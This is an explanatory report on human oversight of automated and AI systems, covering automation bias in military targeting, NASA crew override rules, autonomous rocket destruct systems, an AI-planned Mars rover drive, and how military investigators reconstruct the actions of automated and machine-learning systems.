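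The two rates probably also affect each other. Smith and colleagues cite research which found that people searching for rare targets tend to stop too early, and reviewers may do the same when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. If engineers halved the error rate to five in 1,000, but reviewers came to trust the software so much that they caught only 20% of errors, four of the five wrong targets would still pass.

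### Whether the usual remedies work

The evidence for training is mixed. The cadets did well, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests a short introduction to AI could even make people rely on it more, although they compared people with different backgrounds rather than training anyone. Practice at the task itself may be more useful. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who identified none correctly. Training can also teach the wrong lesson, as when the Army taught Patriot crews to trust their system.

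Showing people how reliable a machine is could help them decide when to doubt it. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, whatever the description. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of both training and confidence scores as inconsistent.

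Showing people more about how the machine works seems somewhat more effective. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* cites earlier studies by the same group in which this helped people use automated advice more accurately, with a small to medium benefit (0.43 standard deviations). But Kahn and colleagues warn that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

A second reviewer who independently caught 60% of the remaining errors would cut the four missed targets to 1.6 on average. None of these experiments tested that arrangement. The aircraft experiment suggests that the second reviewer might defer to the first, because cadets switched to a human analyst's answer almost as often as to an AI's. Each reviewer should therefore record a judgment before seeing the other's.

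None of the experiments isolated the effect of a forced delay either. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds gave people less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so either change could explain why people switched more often. Holbrook and colleagues let participants study the returning picture for as long as they liked, but most still gave in when the robot disagreed, presumably because looking longer could not bring the symbol back. As with the missile warnings, extra time probably helps only if there is something else to check.

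According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that work best make people question the machine's output and verify it independently. For the sergeant, that could mean a screen that displays the word "hostile" only after she has compared the track with the list of friendly flights, which would take some of her twenty seconds.

### From the laboratory to combat

It is hard to say whether people would catch more or fewer mistakes in combat. Half of the aircraft advice and 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions were wrong. A system that armed forces kept using would presumably make fewer mistakes, and reviewers who seldom see an error may be less alert than the people in these experiments. On the other hand, a targeteer knows her job better than an online volunteer does, and she knows that people may die. Danger can also push people towards accepting the machine's answer, because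 a missile crew that wrongly holds fire may be killed, while a volunteer who wrongly rejects advice loses nothing.

Most of these experiments also tested people working alone. In a command post, staff may be under standing orders to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn and colleagues point out that this overreliance would be the fault of the senior officers who set the procedure, not the result of an operator's automation bias.

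The aircraft experiments also covered only *errors of commission*, in which a person follows bad advice, so they could not measure *errors of omission*, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Errors of omission may matter more in cases like Minab, where some staff reportedly expected the software to flag old intelligence. A command could measure both kinds by planting known errors in its exercises, including outdated database entries that trigger no warning, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

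## Who is in charge when a rocket or spacecraft decides for itself?

A radio command can take twenty minutes to reach Mars, and a rocket that has lost control can threaten a town within seconds. Even well-trained people on Earth may be unable to catch a machine's mistake in time, so space agencies decide before launch much of what the machine is allowed to do.

NASA uses the word "autonomous" differently from the Pentagon. In its technical requirements for spacecraft that carry people, NASA (2023) defines an autonomous system as one that can operate without help from Earth. A capsule that astronauts steered by hand after losing radio contact would count as autonomous. NASA calls a function that a machine controls "automated".

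### The flight director, the commander and the range

On a crewed NASA mission, a flight director in the control centre leads the mission and its ground controllers, each of whom watches one group of systems, such as power or communications. The commander is the astronaut in charge on board. During launch, a separate range safety authority protects people on the ground, and its rules can require destroying the rocket even if the flight director would rather keep flying.

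| Who | What they decide | What a machine may do without them |
|---|---|---|
| Flight director | How to run the mission in real time | Keep the crew alive if contact with Earth fails |
| Ground controllers | Which commands to recommend or send for the systems they watch | Isolate a fault |
| Crew commander | What the crew does, and how to protect it in an emergency | Start an escape during launch |
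| Range safety authority | The rules for destroying a rocket | Apply those rules in flight |
| Rover planners | The route | Steer around obstacles along the way |

On the International Space Station, the commander's authority comes from a crew code of conduct. The station's partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and member states of the European Space Agency, and Article 11 of their 1998 agreement on the station required them to develop the code. NASA put it into US federal regulations, at section 1214.403 of title 14 (eCFR, *Space Flight*). Everyone NASA sends to the station must obey the commander, and anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine or up to a year in prison. The other partners must make sure their own astronauts follow the code.

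The commander is the highest authority on board but works under the flight director. She must keep him fully and accurately informed about the station, and she is "solely accountable" to him for the success of the mission, even when another astronaut is in charge of a particular task. She can change the crew's daily routine on her own authority to deal with an emergency. Otherwise she follows his directions and the *flight rules*, which set out decisions the agencies made in advance to reduce discussion during the mission.

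A false alarm in January 2015 tested this arrangement. Instrument readings suggested that ammonia, a poisonous coolant, was leaking into the American part of the station, and the crew sealed themselves in the Russian part. Within hours, controllers worked out that nothing had leaked and that a computer fault had probably caused the readings. Moving the crew, like starting the bombers' engines in 1980, was a step people could reverse if the warning turned out to be wrong.

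On NASA missions that don't involve the station, the commander has more freedom. eCFR gives her "absolute authority" to do whatever she judges necessary to keep order and protect the spacecraft and everyone aboard, including using physical force. She answers to the flight director except in emergencies. The regulation excludes commercially licensed flights, but it should cover a NASA crew traveling to the Moon in a NASA capsule. However, her legal authority is of little use if the controls don't let her take over from the computer.

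### When a crew can take over

NASA requires designers to let the crew override high-level automation, such as a change of mode or an automatic *abort*, which ends the mission early to bring the crew home. The exception is when switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe, meaning a death, a permanent disability, or the loss of a major part of the spacecraft that could lead to either.

The crew must also be able to steer. NASA exempts the climb through the atmosphere, roughly the first 30 kilometres, if engineers find that manual control would bring no benefit. To avoid breaking up or overheating there, a rocket has to follow its path so closely that a pilot could do little except copy the computer's guidance.

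Above that height, NASA does not count "limiting the crew to choices presented by the automated guidance function" as manual control. The simulated delivery drone that greyed out unsafe actions would not meet this requirement. NASA wants manual control partly in case the automated guidance fails.

NASA wants such protections because engineers can hardly ever prove that complex software contains no hazardous behaviour. The spacecraft must therefore be able to limit the harm if the software does something dangerous. People also make mistakes, so the spacecraft must survive at least one accidental action by an operator, including a controller on the ground, even after another system has failed.

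During launch there may be no time to consult anyone, so the spacecraft must start an abort automatically when it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically. NASA expects the crew and ground control to have more data than the automatic system, so each must also be able to start an abort that the software has missed. In practice, the crew has less power to block an automatic abort, because an astronaut who thought the alarm was false might have only seconds to check.

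Some functions have to work without human help. In its software handbook, NASA asks designers of the functions that keep astronauts alive to consider that the crew may be absent or incapacitated. Astronauts get more control when an uncrewed ship approaches theirs. They must at least be able to order it to hold, continue or back away.

The NASA programme and its technical experts decide how to meet these requirements and record their decisions in a certification plan. The NASA administrator must then certify the whole system before its first crewed flight. If a crew later found that an override didn't work, an investigator could look in these records for the people who had accepted the design.

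NASA and SpaceX are now in a dispute over this requirement. They disagree about whether SpaceX's lunar lander, a version of its Starship rocket, lets the crew override the automation during descent, according to *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* by NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). The watchdog's March 2026 report described a "worsening trend" in the risk, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. If the two sides don't agree before the critical design review, a late milestone in development, automation could become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make expensive late changes.

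Neither account includes SpaceX's side. An engineer could argue that a pilot would be more likely than the computer to crash such a tall vehicle, and the dispute may then be about whether NASA's exception applies. SpacePolicyOnline describes the requirement as covering all phases of flight, which is slightly too broad because there is an exemption for Earth's atmosphere, but that exemption doesn't apply to a lander on the Moon. NASA's position is awkward because SpaceX designs, builds and owns the lander under a fixed-price contract, while NASA remains responsible for the safety of the crew.

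### Destroying a straying rocket

For decades, a range safety officer on the ground tracked each rocket and, if it crossed a limit, sent a radio command that set off explosives on board. This required the rocket to stay within reach of ground radar and radio stations.

The Autonomous Flight Safety System replaced the officer who sent that command. *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* (Herman, 2017) describes it as a self-contained unit mounted on the rocket. Its processors track the rocket's position using satellite navigation and motion sensors, check it against a set of rules, and destroy the rocket if the rules require it. The system first flew operationally on a SpaceX Falcon 9 on 19 February 2017.

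People do their part before launch:

1. Safety analysts work out where wreckage could fall on this particular flight and write the mission rules.
2. Engineers test the unit and its explosives against the same requirements for design, performance and reliability that applied to the old radio system.
3. The safety authority approves the rules and the hardware. For a commercially licensed launch, the operator also needs the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).
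4. Engineers load the rules into the unit as a data file.

A typical rule concerns the point where the wreckage would land if the engines stopped now. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the fall takes t = (v + √(v² + 2gh)) / g seconds, where h is the rocket's height, v its upward speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a rocket is 30 kilometres up and climbing at 500 metres a second.

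- Time to fall: (500 + √(250,000 + 588,000)) / 9.8 ≈ 144 seconds
- Landing point if it is also drifting sideways at 50 metres a second: 50 × 144 ≈ 7 kilometres off course

The analysts might set the rule so that the unit destroys the rocket once this landing point crosses a line a few kilometres offshore. The rocket itself could still be well out to sea.

Howard Schindzielorz, then chief engineer of the Air Force wing that ran the Florida range, said the system "shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process". It also reacts faster than a person, works beyond the horizon and can follow several returning boosters at once. Herman was an Air Force press officer, which is a reason for some caution about her claims of cost savings, but her account of who writes the rules is straightforward.

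The disadvantage is that the unit can use only the judgment that analysts put into the file. An officer at a console might have waited a second if the data looked like a sensor fault. If an analyst enters the wrong line and nobody notices, the unit will destroy a healthy rocket.

If the rocket carries astronauts, NASA requires a destruct command to start their escape first, then delay the explosion long enough for them to get clear. This leaves a dangerous rocket in flight for longer, so the analysts have to allow for the delay when they draw their lines.

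The full Starship rocket made its first test flight, without a crew, on 20 April 2023. It lost several engines and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. Its flight safety system issued the destruct command and the explosives went off, but the rocket broke up only after an unplanned delay of about 40 seconds, by Elon Musk's estimate. A rocket moving at 500 metres a second would travel 20 kilometres in that time.

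The system had ordered the destruction, so an officer on the ground sending the same command to the same explosives would have done no better. The weakness was in how SpaceX had designed and tested the explosives, and only someone reviewing that work before launch could have caught it.

SpaceX investigated under the FAA's supervision. When the FAA closed the case in September 2023, it listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. SpaceX improved the system and requalified it. On the second flight, that November, the system detected that the upper stage had broken a mission rule and destroyed the stage. The FAA could keep Starship on the ground until it was satisfied, but it had no way to make the rocket explode sooner during the April flight.

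### Driving on Mars

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA. A radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel that far. During the rover's drives in December 2025, the distance was 362 million kilometres, or about 20 minutes for a signal, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

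An engineer who saw the rover sliding would therefore be seeing it 20 minutes late, and her order to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive. On 10 December Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that average speed, it would have travelled about 65 metres in the 40 minutes before the order arrived.

Rover planners therefore approve a route beforehand. They study images and slopes and set *waypoints*, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts following new instructions. Between waypoints the rover steers itself. Its software uses pairs of images to map the height of the ground and picks a path that avoids obstacles. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover has driven most of its journey this way. But a path that looks safe on a height map can still cross soft sand, like the sand that permanently trapped an earlier rover, Spirit,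 in 2009.

For the drives of 8 and 10 December, JPL's engineers had Anthropic's model Claude choose the waypoints. They gave it data and lessons from years of driving. Claude identified boulders, sand ripples and other hazards in orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a route, revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

To check the result, the engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, modelling more than 500,000 variables to predict its positions and any hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves and made a few small changes. One stretch ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Photographs from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than the images from orbit, so the drivers laid out that stretch more precisely than Claude had.

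Anthropic acknowledges that Claude had not seen those photographs, but JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, and that human planners had no input into the route. Anthropic's version is more believable, since a company promoting its product has little reason to invent a limitation.

As with the false missile warnings, the correction came from evidence the machine didn't have. The simulation might not have been enough, because it can test a route only against the terrain engineers have put into it.

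The two drives are weak evidence that the reviewers would catch a bad route, because this route needed so little correction. Neither account gives the length of the review or the number of people who took part. The engineers expect Claude to halve the time they spend planning routes, which would make the review a larger share of the human work. Cutting the review as well would be risky.

After a drive, planners use a tool called Caspian to understand why the rover chose one path over the others. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a Caspian reconstruction, with black lines for the paths the rover was considering and blue lines for its wheel tracks. The reconstruction uses data from the drive itself, which makes it better evidence than an explanation that software writes later. But it doesn't show why Claude put the waypoints where it did.

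### Satellites that avoid collisions

People could control satellites in low orbit with almost no delay, but there are too many close approaches for them to judge each one. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites receive forecasts of close approaches and move themselves when the estimated chance of a collision passes a limit the company has set. SpaceX reported about 144,000 such manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or almost 800 a day.

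In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its weather satellite Aeolus out of the way of a Starlink satellite. The estimated risk of a collision had risen after the two operators first discussed it, but SpaceX's staff missed the update. The company later blamed a bug in its paging system. An automatic manoeuvre would avoid that failure, but if both satellites dodged, they could move into each other's path.

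NASA and SpaceX dealt with this problem in a 2021 agreement that resembles a right-of-way rule for ships. Starlink satellites move out of the way, and NASA's spacecraft stay on course unless SpaceX tells NASA otherwise. This depends on SpaceX noticing when one of its satellites can't move and telling NASA in time.

The US Space Force tracks objects in orbit and warns operators about close approaches, but it doesn't steer private satellites. SpaceX's engineers therefore make the main safety decision when they choose the limit. If they set it too high, a satellite may stay put when it should have moved. If they set it too low, the satellites waste fuel and other operators have more trouble predicting where they will be. (Which government would have to pay for a collision is a question for space law.)

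### Current Space Force and NASA policy

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would cover a Space Force satellite that selected and attacked other satellites, but not an unarmed one that moved to avoid a collision. The department's ethical principles and the June 2026 memorandum would still apply to the unarmed satellite if it used AI, but they don't specify which officer should be able to switch it off.

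The Space Force's data and AI plan for the 2025 fiscal year is a management plan covering governance, training, faster adoption and partnerships. The service does not appear to have published a general rule on who must approve or halt an autonomous manoeuvre. Its rules are clearer at the launch ranges it took over from the Air Force, where the safety authority must accept the flight safety system before a rocket flies.

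NASA has both general AI principles and detailed engineering rules. Its 2021 framework for the ethical use of AI includes accountability. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires civilian agencies to keep human oversight of "high-impact" AI, including AI that can significantly affect human safety or valuable government property. A model that plans routes for a rover costing more than two billion dollars might qualify as high-impact. But the memo allows exemptions for limited pilot projects, which might cover the December drives because they were a demonstration.

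The human-rating rules would matter more to an astronaut, since they specify what her controls must do. NASA approved the 2023 human-rating standard, but the cover still has a warning that it is an unapproved draft. NASA's list of directives still includes the older one on certification, with what appears to be an expiry date of 10 July 2025.

### What is different about weapons

Fixing the rules in advance is easier for a rocket than for a weapon. The flight safety unit uses the rocket's position and where it would fall, and engineers can measure both. The airfield battery has to identify objects. Identifying rocks on Mars can be hard too, but the battery may also face an enemy trying to fool it.

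The consequences of a mistake also differ. If the unit destroys a healthy rocket with nobody aboard, the operator loses a lot of money, but if it fails to destroy one heading for a town, people may die. The analysts can therefore make the rules strict and accept some false alarms. The battery commander can't, because firing too readily may kill a friendly pilot and holding back may let a missile through.

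People can therefore oversee the rocket almost entirely before launch, when analysts have time to debate a line on a map and test it in simulations. The battery's rules also need that kind of review, but they can't replace the sergeant's judgment, because nobody can list in advance every aircraft that might return with a broken transponder.

The sergeant could still benefit from the way a launch range handles changes. Nobody above the Army had to approve the update to her battery's threshold. At a range, moving a destruct line by a few kilometres would require a new rules file, which the safety authority would have to accept before launch.

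## Who investigates, and how do they reconstruct what the system did?

If the airfield battery shot down the friendly aircraft, several teams with different powers could investigate at the same time. According to a U.S. Army (2022) briefing, one event can lead to command, criminal, financial liability and line-of-duty investigations, among others. A line-of-duty investigation can affect benefits after an injury or death. A safety investigation may run alongside these. The sergeant might have to answer one investigator's questions but be free to refuse another's.

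| Inquiry | Who starts it | Whom it can compel | What the public sees | Can it lead to punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army command investigation | A commander | Service members and federal employees, through their superiors | Nothing, unless the Army releases it | Yes |
| Safety investigation | A senior commander | Mainly service members and federal employees | Usually only basic facts | No, commanders may not use its confidential statements for discipline |
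| Air Force accident board | The head or deputy head of a major command | Mainly service members and federal employees | A report written for release | Yes, although courts may not consider its opinion on the cause |
| Criminal investigation | Military investigators, often after a commander's report | Anyone covered by a subpoena or search authorisation, but suspects may stay silent | Little before a trial | Yes, including a court-martial |
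| Pentagon inspector general | The inspector general, sometimes after a complaint or a request from Congress | Defense Department staff, and outsiders by subpoena | Often an unclassified report | Only if other officials act on its findings |
| NASA mishap board | A senior NASA official | NASA staff, and contractors as their contracts require | Usually a report with protected material removed | No, its purpose is prevention |
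| Company inquiry after a commercial launch failure | The launch company, under FAA rules | The company's own staff | Often only an FAA summary | The FAA can fine the company or suspend its licence |

### The command investigation

The U.S. Army's *Army Regulation 15–6* (2016) sets the rules for most command investigations. Army guidance allows a commander at any level to appoint an officer for an informal investigation, but someone more senior must make the appointment for serious accidents, and friendly fire has additional rules. No one who is likely to be a witness or has a stake in the result may appoint an investigation, which would rule out the battery commander, who chose the battery's mode.

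The investigating officer has to consider the evidence on all sides and decide what most probably happened. This standard, *preponderance of the evidence*, is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The officer should also look at training, resources, policy and leadership where relevant, and so could ask who approved the update that lowered the threshold for "hostile".

The investigating officer might not get an answer, because he generally cannot subpoena witnesses. Commanders can order the sergeant to appear, but she may stay silent if her answers could incriminate her. The engineer who changed the threshold probably works for a contractor, so the officer can only invite him to answer questions. The officer may therefore learn a great deal about how the sergeant used the software but very little about how the company designed it.

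Commanders can use the evidence to remove the sergeant from her post. Before they do, they must normally give her written notice, the relevant findings and evidence, and at least ten days to reply, but she has no right to a hearing. The Army also suspends favourable personnel actions, such as promotion, for a soldier under suspicion.

An ordinary command investigation is less able to examine the conduct of officers at the top of the chain of command. Generally, only five senior Army officials, including the secretary and the Army's inspector general, may order an inquiry into misconduct by a general. An investigating officer who comes across an allegation against a general must ask their legal adviser how to notify the inspector general.

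The report stays private unless the appointing authority or a freedom-of-information official approves its release. A command can withhold the findings for a long time, as with the unpublished Minab inquiry.

### Why one crash can need two boards

A safety investigation is meant to stop the same accident from happening again. Investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, so a pilot can admit to misreading a screen without ending her career. The promise can also cover a manufacturer that might otherwise say as little as possible for fear of a lawsuit.

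The Air Force then convenes a separate accident board to produce a public report and preserve evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action. The board can use factual material from the safety investigation, such as flight data, but must interview witnesses again without the promise of confidentiality. This seems sensible, but it means the published report may be less candid than the one the Air Force keeps.

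Federal law bars civil and criminal courts from considering the accident board's opinion on the cause as evidence. A prosecutor who wanted to blame the pilot would have to prove the cause again from the logs, records and witnesses.

NASA's mishap boards resemble the safety investigation. If a board finds signs of a crime, other investigators take over that part of the case.

Criminal investigators can obtain a contractor's files, which the command's investigating officer cannot demand. But they need some reason to suspect an offence, and choosing a threshold badly probably isn't an offence. The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena a contractor without suspecting a crime, so that office may be better placed to ask why the update went out. But it mostly examines programmes and senior officials' conduct, and would not normally investigate a single accident.

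### When the company investigates

After a commercial launch failure, the company usually leads the inquiry under a plan that the FAA has accepted. The FAA can take part and demand more work. The agency did not release SpaceX's report on Starship's first flight because it contained proprietary and export-controlled information.

Military programmes also depend on manufacturers to help investigate crashes. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is building to fly alongside Air Force fighters, crashed shortly after takeoff in California. The company and the Air Force investigated together, and flight tests resumed less than seven weeks later, according to Defense One. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President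 Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the company's president said the autopilot was a new design.

This explanation is believable, since the company was admitting a fault in its own product. But it doesn't explain where the wrong weight came from. A technician could have entered it, or the software could have miscalculated it from good data, and different people would be responsible for each error.

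Even an independent agency may start from the company's account. In February 2025, an Amazon delivery drone crashed in Oregon during a test of its emergency landing function. The analysis in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) opens with what Amazon reported about the test. Amazon was best placed to describe the test, but an investigator would want to check its account against the drone's data.

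### How investigators reconstruct an event

Investigators of the battery's mistake would try to run the twenty seconds again. The work has roughly six steps.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Someone takes the battery out of use before a restart erases its memory or an update replaces its software. Technicians copy the logs, settings and exact software version, and calculate a *hash* for each file, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.
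2. **Align the clocks.** The radar, the console and the launcher may each keep slightly different time, so investigators look for an event that they all recorded.
3. **Recover the operator's inputs.** These include the buttons the sergeant pressed and the mode she was in. Investigators also need to know what her screen showed, because the system may have held information that it never displayed.
4. **Replay the event.** Engineers feed the recorded radar data into the same software version and check whether it labels the aircraft "hostile" again.
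5. **Vary the inputs.** They change one thing at a time, such as restoring the old threshold or adding a working transponder, to find out which changes would have prevented the shooting.
6. **Test rival explanations.** They work out what each explanation predicts and look for evidence that would fit one but not the others.

A small clock error can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the radar log shows the label changing to "hostile" at 14.0 seconds past the minute, while the console log shows the sergeant firing at 13.1. She appears to have fired before the label changed. But the radar recorded the missile's launch at 15.3 seconds and the console recorded it at 13.5, so the radar's clock was 1.8 seconds ahead of the console's. On the radar's clock, she fired at 14.9 seconds, which was 0.9 seconds after the label changed.

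- Radar clock ahead of the console: 15.3 − 13.5 = 1.8 seconds
- Label change on the console's clock: 14.0 − 1.8 = 12.2 seconds
- Time between the label and the shot: 13.1 − 12.2 = 0.9 seconds

She fired after the label changed, but had less than a second to check it. Another event recorded by both clocks would show whether the gap between them was constant.

An MQ-9A Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, crashed at Kanoya in Japan on 22 August 2023. The operator's inputs were central to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash. The board could trace what the aircraft and the pilot did second by second.

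| Time after touchdown | Aircraft | Pilot's throttle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Lands normally | Moves to idle |
| 3 seconds | Loses the pilot's signal and automatically applies full power to take off again | Stays at idle |
| 12 seconds | Leaves the runway | Stays at idle |
| 18 seconds | Regains the signal, returns control to the pilot and cuts power to match his throttle | Stays at idle |
| 29 seconds | Is already stalling, and pitches up steeply on his command | Moves to full power |
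| 33 seconds | Hits the runway | |

The board blamed the lost signal, the pilot's failure to carry out the go-around procedure and the sensor operator's failure to check his settings. The standard procedure in this situation was to match the throttle to the aircraft's automatic setting or disconnect the ground station. The pilot had 15 seconds to do so before the signal returned. However, the recordings suggest that the crew knew the aircraft was going around but did not realise that its lost-link software was flying it.

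The finding against the crew is fair under that procedure. But the board's list of causes and contributing factors did not include the design, which gave control back to an idling throttle just after takeoff. An engineer could have asked why the aircraft did not maintain power until the pilot's controls matched.

Simulator replays can help settle whether a crew should have done better. After a Reaper crashed in Africa in February 2024, investigators recreated the flight in a simulator and found that a response within 18 seconds would probably have saved the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*. That finding supports blaming the pilot. After a 2015 crash, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, other crews faced the same conditions in a simulator and also missed the signs of a failing engine bearing. This is stronger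 evidence because crews in a simulator may expect trouble. The aircraft had given no audible warning, so the design looks more at fault than the crew.

Investigators also need evidence from outside the machine. In December 2024, two Amazon drones cut their own power and fell from about 200 feet, four minutes apart. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) cited NTSB documents showing that false readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, had led the software to treat the drones as already on the ground. It added that a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. But according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found that no rain had fallen in the area that day. Rain therefore probably didn't cause the false readings, though those readings could still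 explain the crashes.

### A Reaper without a wreck

On 31 August 2025 another Reaper lost its engine after almost 19 hours in the air, somewhere in Centcom's region. Two automatic attempts to restart the engine failed, as did two more by the crew in South Dakota. The crew then landed the aircraft on open ground, where its landing gear collapsed. US forces removed the sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest, so the investigators had no engine to examine.

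The deputy commander of Air Combat Command, which supplies the Air Force's combat aircraft, appointed an accident board three months later. The board used data logs, maintenance records and interviews, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash. The board sent the logs to General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, for analysis.

The logs ruled out several explanations. Both tanks still held fuel, the control surfaces had responded to every command, the crew had followed their checklists, and the weather was calm. The logs did show a sudden change in fuel flow and a fault in a speed sensor inside the fuel control unit, which regulates how much fuel reaches the engine.

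General Atomics then reproduced the pattern in the fuel reading by suddenly closing a shutoff valve in the laboratory. That is good evidence that the valve closed in flight, but it doesn't explain why. The company knew of earlier units in which a wire had rubbed against the casing. Honeywell, which had serviced the engine, had seen a wire short and spark in a test. A worn wire could explain both the sensor fault and the stray voltage that closed the valve.

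Maintenance records made this more plausible. Honeywell had installed a different fuel control unit in April, and its standard inspection did not include removing the unit's top cover, so nobody would have seen a worn wire inside. Mechanics installed the engine on 28 August, and it failed on its first flight. The Reaper, unlike most aircraft, does not need a check flight after an engine change.

The board concluded by a preponderance of the evidence that the wire was the cause. This seems reasonable, but the evidence is weaker because nobody could inspect the wire. The board's analysis describes the wire's failure as "likely", but that word does not appear in Air Combat Command's press release, *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026). General Atomics also had an interest in the finding, because a fault in a part that Honeywell had serviced would reflect less badly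 on General Atomics' own design.

The report also puts the start of the engine failure at 14:03:43 in one passage and the jump in fuel flow at 14:03:45 in another. If the engine failed first, a loss of fuel could not have caused the failure. Both passages cite the same page of evidence, so the discrepancy is more likely a slip in the report than a contradiction in the data. The report also says in one passage that the fuel flow settled at 235 pounds an hour, and in another that it fell to zero. Both may have happened in turn, but only zero clearly fits a closed valve.

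According to Air Combat Command, another board that investigated a December 2024 Reaper crash found that a coupling between the engine and propeller had failed, but could not determine why without the wreckage. The 2025 board could go further because it had the laboratory test and earlier examples of the same fault.

White (2026) reported in Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the crash was not publicly known until the board's report came out in August 2026, almost a year after it happened.

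### What changes when the system learns

The Reaper's automatic restart follows fixed instructions that engineers can read. A machine-learning model instead depends on *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and it can have billions of them. If a contractor retrains the battery's recognition model after the shooting and keeps only the new weights, a replay will test a different model. That model might label the aircraft correctly, and investigators could wrongly conclude that the sergeant had misread her screen.

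A language model's output also depends on its *prompt*, the text it receives. This can include an officer's question, instructions from the developer that the officer never sees, and documents that the software fetched. An investigator who has only the question can't recreate the recommendation. If the documents came from a database that changes daily, she also needs a copy of what it contained when the software fetched them.

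Some models choose partly at random among likely words, so the same prompt can produce a different answer. One replay then proves very little. If a model makes a particular error with probability *p*, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent replays is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error that occurs in 5% of runs:

- Chance of missing it in 20 replays: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%
- Replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once: ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 59

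A contractor who ran the model 20 times without an error could not rule it out as the cause of a failure. Investigators should report how often an error appears and under what settings. Turning off random sampling makes reruns more consistent, but small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic can still change an answer.

Even a perfect replay would show only that the model produces the label from those inputs. To find out what drove the label, engineers would have to vary the speed, altitude or missing transponder signal. (How much weight the model's own explanation deserves is a separate dispute.)

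### Whether the rules require these records

The Pentagon's purchasing rules could require the records that its directive on autonomous weapons does not list. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying custom software. They imagined a programme that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person, and followed it through the planning documents the rules require. They did the same for conventional flight-planning software.

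For each concern, the guidance was rated *explicit* if it gave a direct instruction, *partial* if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and *absent* if there was nothing useful.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting programme | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The core rules leave some AI-specific advice to separate guidance |
| Data | Partial | Minimum standards for recording where training data came from, who labelled it and which version was used |
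| Security and traceability | Partial | A required record linking the data, weights, software and settings of each release |
| Maintenance and updates | Partial | Clear triggers for retraining a model or approving it again |
| Human oversight | Partial | A dedicated planning document or a review that checks whether people can supervise and override the system |

The traceability gap matters most to an investigator. Lugo and Davis warn that without a record for each release, a programme office may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software exploit, corrupted training data, a compromised model or an outside component. The rules worked better for the flight-planning software because ordinary version control is usually enough to identify a conventional program. By the same reasoning, the battery's threshold change should be easy to trace if it was a normal software setting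 and harder if it came from retraining.

The Pentagon has general principles on accountability, override and shutting systems down, and a careful programme manager could write them into a contract. The "partial" rating for human oversight means that nothing in the core process requires her to prove, before development starts, that she has done so, not that programmes lack oversight.

The study is a useful reading of the rules but weak evidence of what programmes do. One researcher did all the coding, the programmes were fictional, and it covered only the planning phase. It may also slightly overrate the rules on updates, because it counts a White House budget office memo on monitoring AI after purchase. That memo exempts national security systems, which would almost certainly include targeting software. But the study's documents were collected in November 2025, before the Pentagon's September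 2026 rules on recording the AI models that teams use to write and test software. Those rules help to trace how a program was built, but do not clearly cover a model inside the finished weapon.

Lugo and Davis propose a separate track for AI within the pathway, with a required annex on training data and a record linking each model to its data. An investigator could then identify which model the battery was running. The proposal would not preserve the radar data, prompts and button presses from the day of the incident, so the Pentagon would also need a rule on what systems must log and how long those logs must be kept. The Army must keep investigation reports for at least five years, or ten in high-profile cases, but this does not help an investigator if the battery has already overwritten its logs.

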